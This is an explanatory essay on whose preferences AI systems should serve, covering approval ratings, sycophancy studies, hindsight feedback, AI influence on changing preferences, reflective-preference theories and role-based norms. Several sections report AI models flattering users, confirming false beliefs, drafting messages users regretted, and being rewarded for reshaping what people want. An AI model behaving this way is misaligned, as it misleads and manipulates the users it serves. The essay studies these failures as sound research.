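Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit their model to data. They also make a normative assumption by treating the deliberate system's preferences as the person's actual preferences. This seems right for someone who resents losing an evening to celebrity gossip, but less so for someone who enjoys watching football while thinking they ought to watch only lectures.

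The model also assumes that users know how much time they will waste, which is why they leave once the benefit becomes negative. Someone who believed each evening that they would stop after five items might keep returning to a platform that always left them worse off. Engagement would then never collapse, so the platform would get no warning.

### Approval and later regret

Chatbot users can rate a reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which seems a better guide to what they want than the time they spend chatting. But they usually give these ratings before they know how the advice turned out.

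Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. (Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic.) They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't true to their own values, or acts against those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly rated *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. They rated three kinds of risk as none, mild, moderate or severe:

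- **Reality distortion** is severe if the AI confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- **Value judgement distortion** is severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI.
- **Action distortion** is severe if the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

A smaller model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude itself rated the rest. In a test, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, so the rates are approximate.

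Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those on software development.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe potential had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. This doesn't show that the risky replies caused the higher ratings, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated different replies.

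In some conversations, the harm had apparently already happened. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs of this kind of harm had far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average, partly because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for. People who had adopted false beliefs mostly went on believing them, and their conversations had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings.

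Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings may show a conflict between what people like in the short term and what is good for them in the long term, or may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They don't consider deference harmful in itself, because it doesn't necessarily lead people to believe falsehoods or act against their values. Someone who is bad at writing to people they're attracted to might be glad, even years later, that an AI had written every message. In that case the thumbs-up was accurate, and an AI that insisted they find their own words would be overriding a real preference.

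The ratings can't show which explanation is right, because nobody asked the users again later. The regretful messages show that some people wish they hadn't deferred, but not how many. Users who were happy with the outcome had little reason to return and say so, and many who were unhappy may not have returned either.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the best from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies changed little as the sets grew. Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This training may have offset users' liking for disempowering replies, but the model did not reliably discourage them.

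### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* means telling people what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with them or praising them more than they deserve. In Sharma and colleagues' data, it was the most common way Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality.

Training on immediate approval can produce sycophancy even if people only slightly prefer flattery, because RLHF amplifies small preferences, as in the example of stressed raters. Under that example's assumptions, if raters choose a flattering answer over a candid one 55% of the time, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by about 7.

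On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to reverse the update because the model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Since several things changed at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

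Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In conversations about relationships, Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Sycophancy occurred in 18% of conversations where users pushed back against Claude's answer, compared with 9% where they didn't, and users pushed back most often about relationships.

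Anthropic then created artificial conversations about relationships in which users pushed back in similar ways. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded both against Anthropic's written principles for how Claude should behave. In a test on real conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic, the next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't say how much of this improvement came from the new training, because the two models also differed in other ways.

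This training replaced users' approval with a standard written by the developer. It can reduce flattery, but the developer then has to decide when agreement is excessive. That is fairly easy when someone wants praise for a bad business plan, but harder when the subject is spirituality, because people disagree about which beliefs an honest friend would challenge.

### Feedback after the consequences are known

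Another way to reduce sycophancy is to ask people to rate answers later. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a shopper that a television has a certain feature. The shopper would probably rate the answer highly in the shop but poorly at home.

Waiting for real consequences would make training slow, so in 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed simulating them. In their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, a language model predicts what will happen after the advice, and the evaluator sees the prediction before rating the advice. They argue that this helps even if the prediction comes from the AI that gave the advice, because the rating then depends less on what the AI led the evaluator to expect.

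Researchers tested the method on AI advisers that helped people choose products, restaurants and online courses. Advisers trained on immediate feedback could raise users' satisfaction while serving them worse. Advisers trained on hindsight feedback did more to help people get what they wanted, in simulations and in a study with human participants. They also did better on standard tests of truthfulness, which they hadn't been trained on.

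These results are encouraging for advice whose effects soon become obvious. The shopper wanted the feature all along and would soon find out whether the television had it. Hindsight would have helped less with the Claude users who adopted conspiracy theories, since most of them still believed the theories afterwards. Hindsight is also less reliable if the advice has changed what the person wants, because the later rating reflects their new preferences rather than the ones they had when they asked.

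### When the AI changes the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual model of reinforcement learning to cover such changes. In the usual model, an AI's actions change the state of the world, and one fixed reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world:

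P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here s is the state of the world, a is the AI's action, and s′ and θ′ are the next values of s and θ. Any step can now have several scores, one from each self the person might be, so the AI needs a rule for which scores to count.

One of their examples is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Nudging gives her energy for the next step, while leaving her alone makes her tired or keeps her tired. Tired Diana scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Energised Diana scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, even for times when she is tired. Over three steps, the totals are:

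| Whose scores count | AI never nudges | AI always nudges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tired Diana's, at every step | 30 | −300 |
| Energised Diana's, at every step | −300 | 300 |
| Those of whichever Diana exists at each step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Those of whichever Diana exists at the end | 30 | 300 |

Under the third rule, the AI accepts a score of −100 at the first step because this turns Diana into someone who likes nudges. If it planned over only two steps, it would leave her alone, because that would score 20 and changing her would score 0. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which an AI can permanently change someone. If the changed person would give higher scores on average, an AI that follows the third rule and plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

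Many people would be happy for the AI to nudge Diana. But Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Most people would say the AI should leave Bob alone, yet no rule that uses only the scores and the effects of each action can treat him differently from Diana.

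The numbers may leave something out, such as how much Bob would resent being deceived. Carroll and colleagues accept this possibility, but they doubt that developers could get people to supply everything relevant as scores.

### What each rule costs

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, all of which either reward an AI for influence that people may not want or can make it too cautious to be useful.

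| Whose preferences count | Main cost |
| --- | --- |
| The current self's, at each step | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| The final self's | The AI can ignore every earlier objection |
| The initial self's | The person may never be able to change their mind |
| Those the person would have had at each step without the AI | The AI can't help them develop better preferences, and may still influence them badly |
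| The current self's, if the AI leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often the AI can do little or nothing |
| The current self's, looking one step ahead | The AI is less capable and may still choose clickbait |
| Those of one self that someone has judged to be right | Someone has to make that judgement |
| Every possible self's, so that none does worse than if the AI did nothing | Often the AI can only do nothing |

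The third rule gives the AI no reason to win over a later self, whose opinion doesn't count, but it can still harm that self. In a counterexample that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. An AI that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he is.

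Existing systems roughly follow some of these rules. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time follows the first, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. RLHF is close to the second, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. Under that rule, persuading the rater by flattery or by hiding information works as well as giving a good answer, which is another way to explain sycophancy. Hindsight feedback also relies on a later self, who is better informed, but the AI can still gain by changing what that later self wants.

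Kleinberg and colleagues follow the seventh rule when they side with the deliberate system, and so do Evans and colleagues when they treat the temptation of a nearby doughnut as a bias. Whether such a judgement can be based on what people would want on reflection is a separate philosophical question.

The last rule is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It lets an AI influence someone if every self would be at least as well off as without the AI, and the AI chooses among the best courses of action that meet this condition. For both Diana and Bob, this means doing nothing, because any nudge makes one of their selves worse off.

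Carroll and colleagues use toy examples, which show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it. But a friend usually helps one person at a time and can see when things are going wrong, whereas a developer has to choose a training objective for millions of users.

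### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the cautious rule would often recommend inaction in practice. This is a fair objection where a person's possible selves disagree, though not where they all favour the same help. Kanwal and Tran argue that influence is neither avoidable nor always bad. They would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within five limits on how it may change that person:

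1. **Inner coherence.** The AI may not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
2. **Reflective endorsement.** When the person looks back at the end, they should not strongly wish that things had gone differently.
3. **Bounded influence.** The person's preferences may not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
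4. **Epistemic integrity.** The AI may not be expected to increase the factual errors in beliefs that shape the person's preferences.
5. **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The third limit, for example, has two parts. If d(t) is the distance at time t between the person's expected preferences with the AI and under some baseline, then

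d(0) + d(1) + … + d(T) ≤ B, and d(t) ≤ δ at every step

where B limits the total influence and δ limits the influence at any one time.

These limits can distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, which the scores alone could not. The fourth limit would protect Bob, because conspiracy theories would give him false beliefs, whereas a nudge to exercise need not deceive Diana. The second limit would not protect Bob, because once he was a conspiracy theorist, he would approve of the change. Counting only the final self's preferences has the same weakness, so the second limit has to be combined with the others.

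Kanwal and Tran offer a framework without a working system or experiments. They leave open how to measure preferences and the distance between them, how much influence to allow, and what baseline to use. For a student, they suggest comparing the AI's influence with a human tutor's instead of with no teaching. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction. A smoker left alone would probably go on wanting cigarettes every morning, so an AI that helped them lose the craving would move their preferences far from that baseline. A strict limit on influence would forbid the help the smoker had asked for, while a loose one might permit an AI to give someone a new craving.

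## Present preferences, reflective preferences or neither

An AI that can change what people want needs a way to decide which of their preferences count. It could serve the preferences they have now, or their *reflective preferences*, the ones they would have with more information, time and careful thought. Or it could follow norms suited to its job and treat preferences as only part of what matters.

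Suppose Maya asks an AI assistant to put all her savings, $50,000, into shares in a small drug company that is about to finish testing its only drug. If the drug works, the shares will triple in value, and if it doesn't, they will be worthless. Maya has been reading an investors' forum and believes the drug has a 60% chance of working, which would make the shares worth $90,000 on average. Based on similar drugs, the AI puts the chance at 20%, which would make the shares worth $30,000 on average. Maya is also excited because a friend has just made a lot of money this way. On Sunday evenings, when she does her accounts, she says she wants a secure retirement.

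### Doing what people ask

If present preferences are what count, the AI should buy the shares, perhaps after telling Maya about the 20%. One argument for this view appeals to autonomy. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who define autonomy as the control people have over their own evaluations and choices. On this definition, an AI respects Maya's autonomy if it shows her the figures and argues with her, but not if it quietly buys a safer fund or puts her off by making the order form tedious.

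Another argument is that outsiders should be humble about what is good for someone else. Thoma (2020) sees this humility as a merit of the liberal tradition in welfare economics. Although the AI knows more than Maya about drug trials, it probably knows less about what $150,000 would mean to her.

Following requests also makes it clear who is accountable. If the AI buys the shares, Maya is responsible for the decision and the developer for carrying it out properly. Anyone can check whether the AI did what she asked by comparing her message with the transaction. Suppose the AI instead buys a fund because it judges that a better-informed Maya would have wanted one, and the shares then triple. She has missed a gain of $100,000 through a decision she never made. The developer can claim that the AI was only following her deeper wishes, and nobody can check this because the better-informed Maya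 doesn't exist.

These arguments assume that Maya has one present preference, but she wants the shares on weekdays and security on Sundays. If the AI always obeyed its user's latest message, it would grant the smoker's eleven o'clock request for cigarettes, and it isn't obvious why the most recent preference should take priority.

### A rule for inconsistent choosers

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to respect people's choices even when those choices conflict. Their rule counts x as better than y for a person only if the person never chooses y when both are available. In symbols,

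x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d), for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y

Here X is a set of options, and C(X, d) contains the options the person would be willing to choose from X under condition d. The condition d could be the time of day, the wording, or anything else that may affect the choice without being part of what the person gets. G is the set of choice situations that count.

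Suppose Maya can buy a fund, or she can buy the shares through a broker who charges $10 or one who charges $500. She never uses the expensive broker when the cheap one is available, so the AI should use the cheap one. But she picks the shares on weekdays and the fund on Sundays, so the rule ranks neither above the other.

The rule can't produce circular rankings, even for people whose choices are circular. The pizza buyer picks sausage over plain, pineapple over sausage, and plain over pineapple. If all three rankings were unambiguous, each pizza would lose to another, and the buyer could pick nothing from a menu with all three. But the buyer must pick something, say sausage, which shows that pineapple is not always chosen over sausage. The rule then ranks sausage above plain and plain above pineapple, but leaves sausage and pineapple unranked. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other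 rule that never overrules a person's choices ranks fewer pairs of options.

Even so, the rule leaves a lot undecided. In a 1990 experiment, students given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. For someone with both valuations, the rule would rank the mug above $3 and below $8, but it could not compare the mug with $5. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Based on these choices, either strawberry jam or nothing could be best for the shopper.

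The rule can't settle conflicts over time either. Some people would trust the smoker's choice at breakfast, because the craving hasn't started. Others would trust the choice at eleven, because the smoker doesn't fully appreciate what a cigarette is worth until then. The smoker could tell the AI at breakfast to ignore any later request, but Bernheim and Rangel argue that this is just another choice made at a distance from the reward, so it can't objectively settle whether such choices are the better guide.

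The rule ranks more options when it counts fewer choices. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices in which people misunderstand their options, as when American visitors to Britain look only to the left before stepping into the road. A simple test of knowledge might be enough to identify such a choice. If Maya buys shares only when she believes the 60% figure, and picks the fund whenever she knows the AI's figure, excluding her misinformed choices would rank the fund above the shares. Bernheim and Rangel are more doubtful about excluding a choice because it is rare. Maya reads the forum every hour and does her accounts only once a week, on Sunday evening, but that may be when she thinks most clearly.

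Excluding misinformed choices moves the rule towards reflective preferences, but it still relies on how people choose in ordinary situations, not on how they would choose after ideal reflection. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that someone has to decide which conditions to discount, and that the person's own preferences can't settle this, so the rule needs a normative assumption too.

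### What people would want on reflection

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes a person's *manifest preferences* from their *true preferences*. Manifest preferences are the ones the person's behaviour shows, including any that result from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the best state of mind for choosing rationally.

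Harsanyi thinks this distinction is compatible with letting people's own wants decide what is good for them. He argues that when we say someone wants something bad for them, we can only mean that it conflicts with their own deeper preferences. To find Maya's true preference, the AI would correct the 60% to 20% and imagine what she would want once the excitement had passed. She might then choose the fund, or she might still want the shares, perhaps because nothing less than $150,000 would buy her a home. Harsanyi gives a similar example of someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. The ticket is worth only $1 on average, but the buyer may badly need a deposit for a car.

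True preferences therefore needn't be cautious. They may also differ from a sensible person's preferences, since a resource-rational person would rarely reason with the greatest possible care.

The philosopher Richard Brandt described the process in more detail in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly and vividly considers the relevant information. Nobody may use praise, authority or rewards to change the person's mind. If Maya wants the shares because her father mocked cautious people, that desire might fade once she had often thought about where it came from. Brandt limited the information to what is available at the time. Without that limit, the test would depend on what Maya would want if she knew whether the drug worked, and the AI can't base its advice on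 that.

Peter Railton, in papers from 1986, treated the informed self as an adviser. On his account, what is good for someone is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully and vividly informed and made no errors in reasoning. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie might not be thirsty, but he would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Similarly, an informed Maya who could pick stocks brilliantly might enjoy risky trading and still want the actual Maya to buy a fund.

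In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) extends the idea to all of humanity. He starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky proposes that an extremely powerful AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI should also consider how people would develop by living and arguing with one another, and act only where their resulting wishes agree.

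This proposal idealises character as well as knowledge and reasoning. In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is dangerous. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count killing Steve as part of what Fred wants.

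| Account | Information | Reasoning | Feelings and character | Whose preferences count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harsanyi | All relevant facts | The greatest possible care | The best state of mind for choosing | The person's own, once corrected |
| Brandt | All relevant facts available at the time | Repeated, vivid attention to the facts | Only as the facts change them | The person's own that survive |
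| Railton | Complete and vivid | No errors | Only as the facts change them | What the informed self wants for the actual self |
| Yudkowsky | More than people know now | Faster and cleverer | Closer to what people wish they were like | Everyone's, where they agree |

Suppose Maya wishes she cared less about keeping up with her friends. Her true preferences, in Harsanyi's sense, might still include keeping up with them, since a calm and well-informed person can want that. If the AI also idealised her character, that desire might disappear, along with her interest in the shares.

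Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes coherent extrapolated volition as a goal only for an extremely advanced AI whose developers are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated targets. It is not meant for an assistant that handles savings. Yudkowsky also warns against guessing at a friend's deeper wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree.

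Harsanyi also thinks people may sometimes act against what reflection recommends. He gives free choice a value of its own, V, so a less good outcome, W₂, is acceptable if W₂ + V ≥ W₁, where W₁ is the best outcome. He makes this point about moral rules, but it also fits Maya. If the fund is worth 10 to her, the shares 9, and making the decision herself 2, it is better to let her buy the shares than to choose the fund for her. If the shares are worth only 3, the value of deciding for herself doesn't make up the difference.

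He also excludes some true preferences, including those based on sadism, envy and malice, when judging what is best for society. If Maya wanted to invest only to ruin a rival, others would have no obligation to help her, even if she still wanted to after calm reflection.

*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that Harsanyi's reasoning should have led him to favor happiness over corrected preferences. If people's preferences need correcting when they give too little weight to future welfare, then welfare seems to matter more than the preferences. Harsanyi could reply that people want more than happiness. He says that when he gives a friend a present, his main purpose is to please the friend, not himself. Correcting Maya's beliefs about the odds also doesn't require any view about happiness, since she would want to know the correct odds whatever she cared about.

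### Whether reflection has a single end point

What a person would want on reflection may depend on the order in which they consider things, whereas the accounts so far assume that it is definite. Suppose Maya gives security a weight between 0 and 1, and buys the shares if that weight is below 0.5. She starts at exactly 0.5. A vivid story about someone who lost everything moves her halfway towards 1, and one about someone who got rich moves her halfway towards 0.

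- If she reads about the loss first, w goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.375, and she buys the shares.
- If she reads about the gain first, w goes from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.625, and she buys the fund.

More reflection of the same kind doesn't help. If she keeps rereading the two accounts in turn, w ends up alternating between about one third and two thirds, depending on which she has just read. Real people may weigh evidence more evenly, but framing effects are a reason to doubt it, and nobody has observed the effects of years of ideal reflection.

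*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that people can also change their values deliberately, for example by practising an art so that they come to appreciate it. Maya could spend ten years starting companies or ten years looking after her parents, and either way she might end up well informed and glad of her choice. Yudkowsky accepts that different future versions of the same person would want different things, and that different initial definitions of a person's extrapolated wishes might lead to different final ones.

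He replies that an AI should measure how much the possible results vary, act only where they converge, and otherwise leave options open. Whichever route her reflection took, Maya would probably want to know about the 20%, and would not want to pay a broker $500 for something that costs $10. This makes reflective preferences safer to use, but they settle fewer questions. The approach resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule, with possible future selves in place of actual choices, and it leaves similar gaps.

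### Whether the informed self can advise the actual one

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) argued that a fully informed adviser might be unable to compare the lives open to someone, because the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel pointed out that some experiences depend on ignorance, such as growing up in an Amish community without knowing what other lives are possible. Nobody can have that experience while also remembering life in a city. The adviser could live each life in turn and forget it before the next, but would then need to recall them all to compare them, and those memories might not preserve what each life felt like.

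Rosati objected that someone who had absorbed all this information would be a very different person, with different traits and concerns, so it isn't clear why their views should have any authority for the actual person. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how an enormous mathematical pattern would develop. If enough knowledge turned the hunter into someone like the scientist, an AI that pursued the scientist's interests would hardly be helping the hunter.

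Railton's account partly avoids this, because the adviser says what the actual person should want in their actual situation. A brilliant Maya needn't recommend what she herself would enjoy. Sobel answered that the adviser's attitude might still be wrong. We might think we would be better off dead than living with severe brain damage, and a vastly superior adviser might likewise think death better than living as our actual selves.

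Another reply is to idealise less. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation short-distance if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, and long-distance if they would find it incomprehensible. He would let distant selves veto things more easily than demand them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying all cheesecake. In her later work, Rosati proposed that the person must be able to accept the idealising conditions under ordinary good conditions for thinking.

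With these limits, the objection is weak against the corrections Maya most needs. Working out what she would want if she knew that most drugs like this one fail is a short extrapolation, and she can understand that fact without becoming someone else. The objection is stronger when an AI claims that she wouldn't care about money after enough philosophy.

### Whether there is a rational agent inside

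Infante and colleagues doubt that people have consistent preferences underneath their mistakes. They use the term *preference purification* for attempts to work out what people would choose if their reasoning were free of errors. They argue that such attempts assume each person contains a rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that gets in the way.

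They illustrate the problem with Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit has the more prominent place on a cafeteria counter. To find out what Joe really wants, the manager imagines SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, reasoning ability and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be, but this knowledge doesn't determine how he should weigh enjoyment against health. If nothing else settles the matter, he can take whichever is at the front, just as Joe does, without making an error. If someone insisted that he be consistent, he could adopt a preference arbitrarily, but the manager would learn nothing about Joe from it.

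Kleinberg and colleagues identify the rational agent with deliberate thinking. But Infante and colleagues see no obvious reason to expect deliberate thinking to have a full set of preferences of its own, because it probably evolved later than automatic thinking and supports it.

They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two energy suppliers offer the same electricity, and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, it is reasonable to assume the customer wanted to pay less. The right choice is less clear in a 1998 field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, in which workers chose snacks for the following week. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack. Their hunger that day was no reason to want a different snack a week later, but that doesn't show whether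 they should have chosen an apple or a chocolate bar.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that preference purification doesn't need an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On this view, purified preferences can be the ones that would make a person's attitudes coherent, even if they don't already exist in the person's head. This avoids the strange psychology of an inner agent, but there may be several ways to make someone coherent. Joe's attitudes would fit together whether he always preferred cake or always preferred fruit.

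Purification works for Maya's 60% estimate because there is a fact about how often such drugs succeed and she wants to make money. It may not resolve her conflict between a secure retirement and a chance of something better. If her weekday self and her Sunday self both know the odds and still disagree, there may be no further fact about which is the real Maya.

### Checking what someone would have wanted

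Even if a reflective preference exists, an AI could be wrong about it, or a developer could invent a convenient one. Harsanyi admits that we often lack reliable information about people's manifest preferences, and even more so about their true ones. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's wishes while Fred protested, because people are too unreliable at extrapolating and too inclined to interfere with others "for their own good". Calling a computation an extrapolation doesn't make it one. Yudkowsky notes that someone could give the same label to a program that replaced Fred with a potted plant and interpreted the movement of its leaves.

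More data about Maya's behaviour would not fully solve this problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to her too.

But some claims about reflection can be tested. If the AI predicts that Maya would choose the fund if she knew the odds, it can tell her the odds and see whether she does. A developer could make such predictions for thousands of users, inform a random half of them, and publish how often the predictions came true. This works only for corrections that people can absorb in a reasonable time. The explanation must also be neutral, because a persuasive AI could make its prediction come true by frightening the user. Claims about what Maya would want after years of reflection, or as a better person, still can't be checked, and the arguments from accountability and checkability are strongest against those claims.

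### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* defends the third position, "neither". It accepts that informed preferences are a partial solution when people are still learning about the facts or their own tastes, but argues that such preferences don't help when values change through choice, gradual drift or adaptation to bad circumstances. The later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones, so we can't choose between them on that basis.

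The paper therefore proposes that an AI should follow standards suited to its role. People already hold professionals to such standards. In many countries, a broker who only carries out orders can simply buy the shares Maya asks for, whereas a financial adviser must check that an investment suits her before recommending it. Their duties to her differ even though her preferences are the same.

According to the paper, developers who use RLHF already do something similar without describing it that way. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than report what they would want as users. These are standards for a good answer of its kind, and the preference data is only a means of teaching them to the model.

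For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, one that doesn't assume it knows what someone wants or that a preference in one setting applies in another. If Maya likes adventurous holidays, it doesn't conclude that she likes adventurous investments. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision and stays neutral about which option is best. It recognises that her values can take priority over an immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people, so it might refuse if half of the $50,000 belonged to her brother.

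The paper argues that the people affected should negotiate these standards, and that different systems should have different ones. It describes this as more practical than maximising preferences because an AI has to learn a limited set of constraints instead of ranking every outcome. People who disagree about what makes a good life may still agree that an assistant shouldn't hide the odds from Maya.

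### Recent work on norms, and some doubts

Edelman and colleagues (who include Tan Zhi-Xuan, the first author of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*) develop this position. They want AI systems to represent values more richly than rankings do, by including the reasons behind them and their connections to other values. A ranking in which Maya puts the shares first looks the same whether it comes from ambition, social pressure or addiction. A system that also represented her reasons might distinguish a change of values that she would endorse from one caused by manipulation. They admit that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

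*Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) offers some experimental support for using roles. It gave models from five families short instructions to act as a "mother" or "principal", and had critics in similar roles revise the answers. This consistently did better than lists of principles, often by a large margin on some safety benchmarks. But a model that does well on safety benchmarks may not serve an adult who wants to take a legal risk with her own money. A good mother might well refuse to buy Maya's shares. The experiment suggests that a role can convey a lot of guidance in few words, but it doesn't show which role an AI should have.

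*Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that role-appropriate standards may sometimes override preferences, not just guide how an AI interprets them. This makes the choice of role more important, because a developer that calls its product a "wealth coach" instead of an "assistant" may have given itself permission to overrule Maya.

Norms also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises preference-based training because the deployed model follows norms as they stood when the data was collected. Training a model once on a list of agreed norms would create the same problem. *Reading the Room* (2026) proposes that AI systems should instead learn the norms that a community currently shares and enforces. In its experiments, however, language models tended to copy behaviour that was not part of any norm. Young children do this too, because they assume that an adult's pointless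 gesture must have a purpose. On Maya's forum, a model might see many people stake their savings on one company and mistake this common habit for an accepted standard.

Some evidence suggests that researchers rarely say what they are aligning AI with. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They chose papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited at least one of four influential works, mostly about training on human feedback, so the sample probably overstates the reliance on preferences and misses the latest work. But *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) similarly finds that researchers often leave their normative concepts unspecified, don't define whose norms they mean, and rarely justify their choices, so replacing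 "preferences" with "norms" would not by itself solve these problems.

### Agreeing on the norms

Someone also has to decide which norms an AI should follow, which raises the same choice between present and reflective judgement. Suppose the users of an investment assistant vote on whether it should make large trades immediately or state the odds and wait a day. Most vote for immediate trades, but after an afternoon talking with people who have lost their savings, most prefer the delay. The developer has to decide which result counts, just as the AI had to decide between Maya's weekday and Sunday preferences.

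*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recognises that people will often disagree, and suggests that AI systems could follow norms that people *would* agree on. It gives the example of letting copyright holders veto a model's reproduction of their work. One possible justification is that everyone would prefer this policy on reflection, once they properly understood its costs and benefits. Harsanyi makes the same kind of claim about individuals, and this one has the same weaknesses. What people would agree to may depend on the order of the discussion, and nobody can check an AI's account of it.

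*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) relies on reflection more openly. It rejects aligning AI with aggregated preferences and proposes a minimum standard that requires AI to be accurate rather than flattering and competent rather than merely reassuring. It defends this standard as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter. That may well be true, since few people would, on reflection, ask for an assistant that misled them. But this defense bases the standard on reflective preferences.

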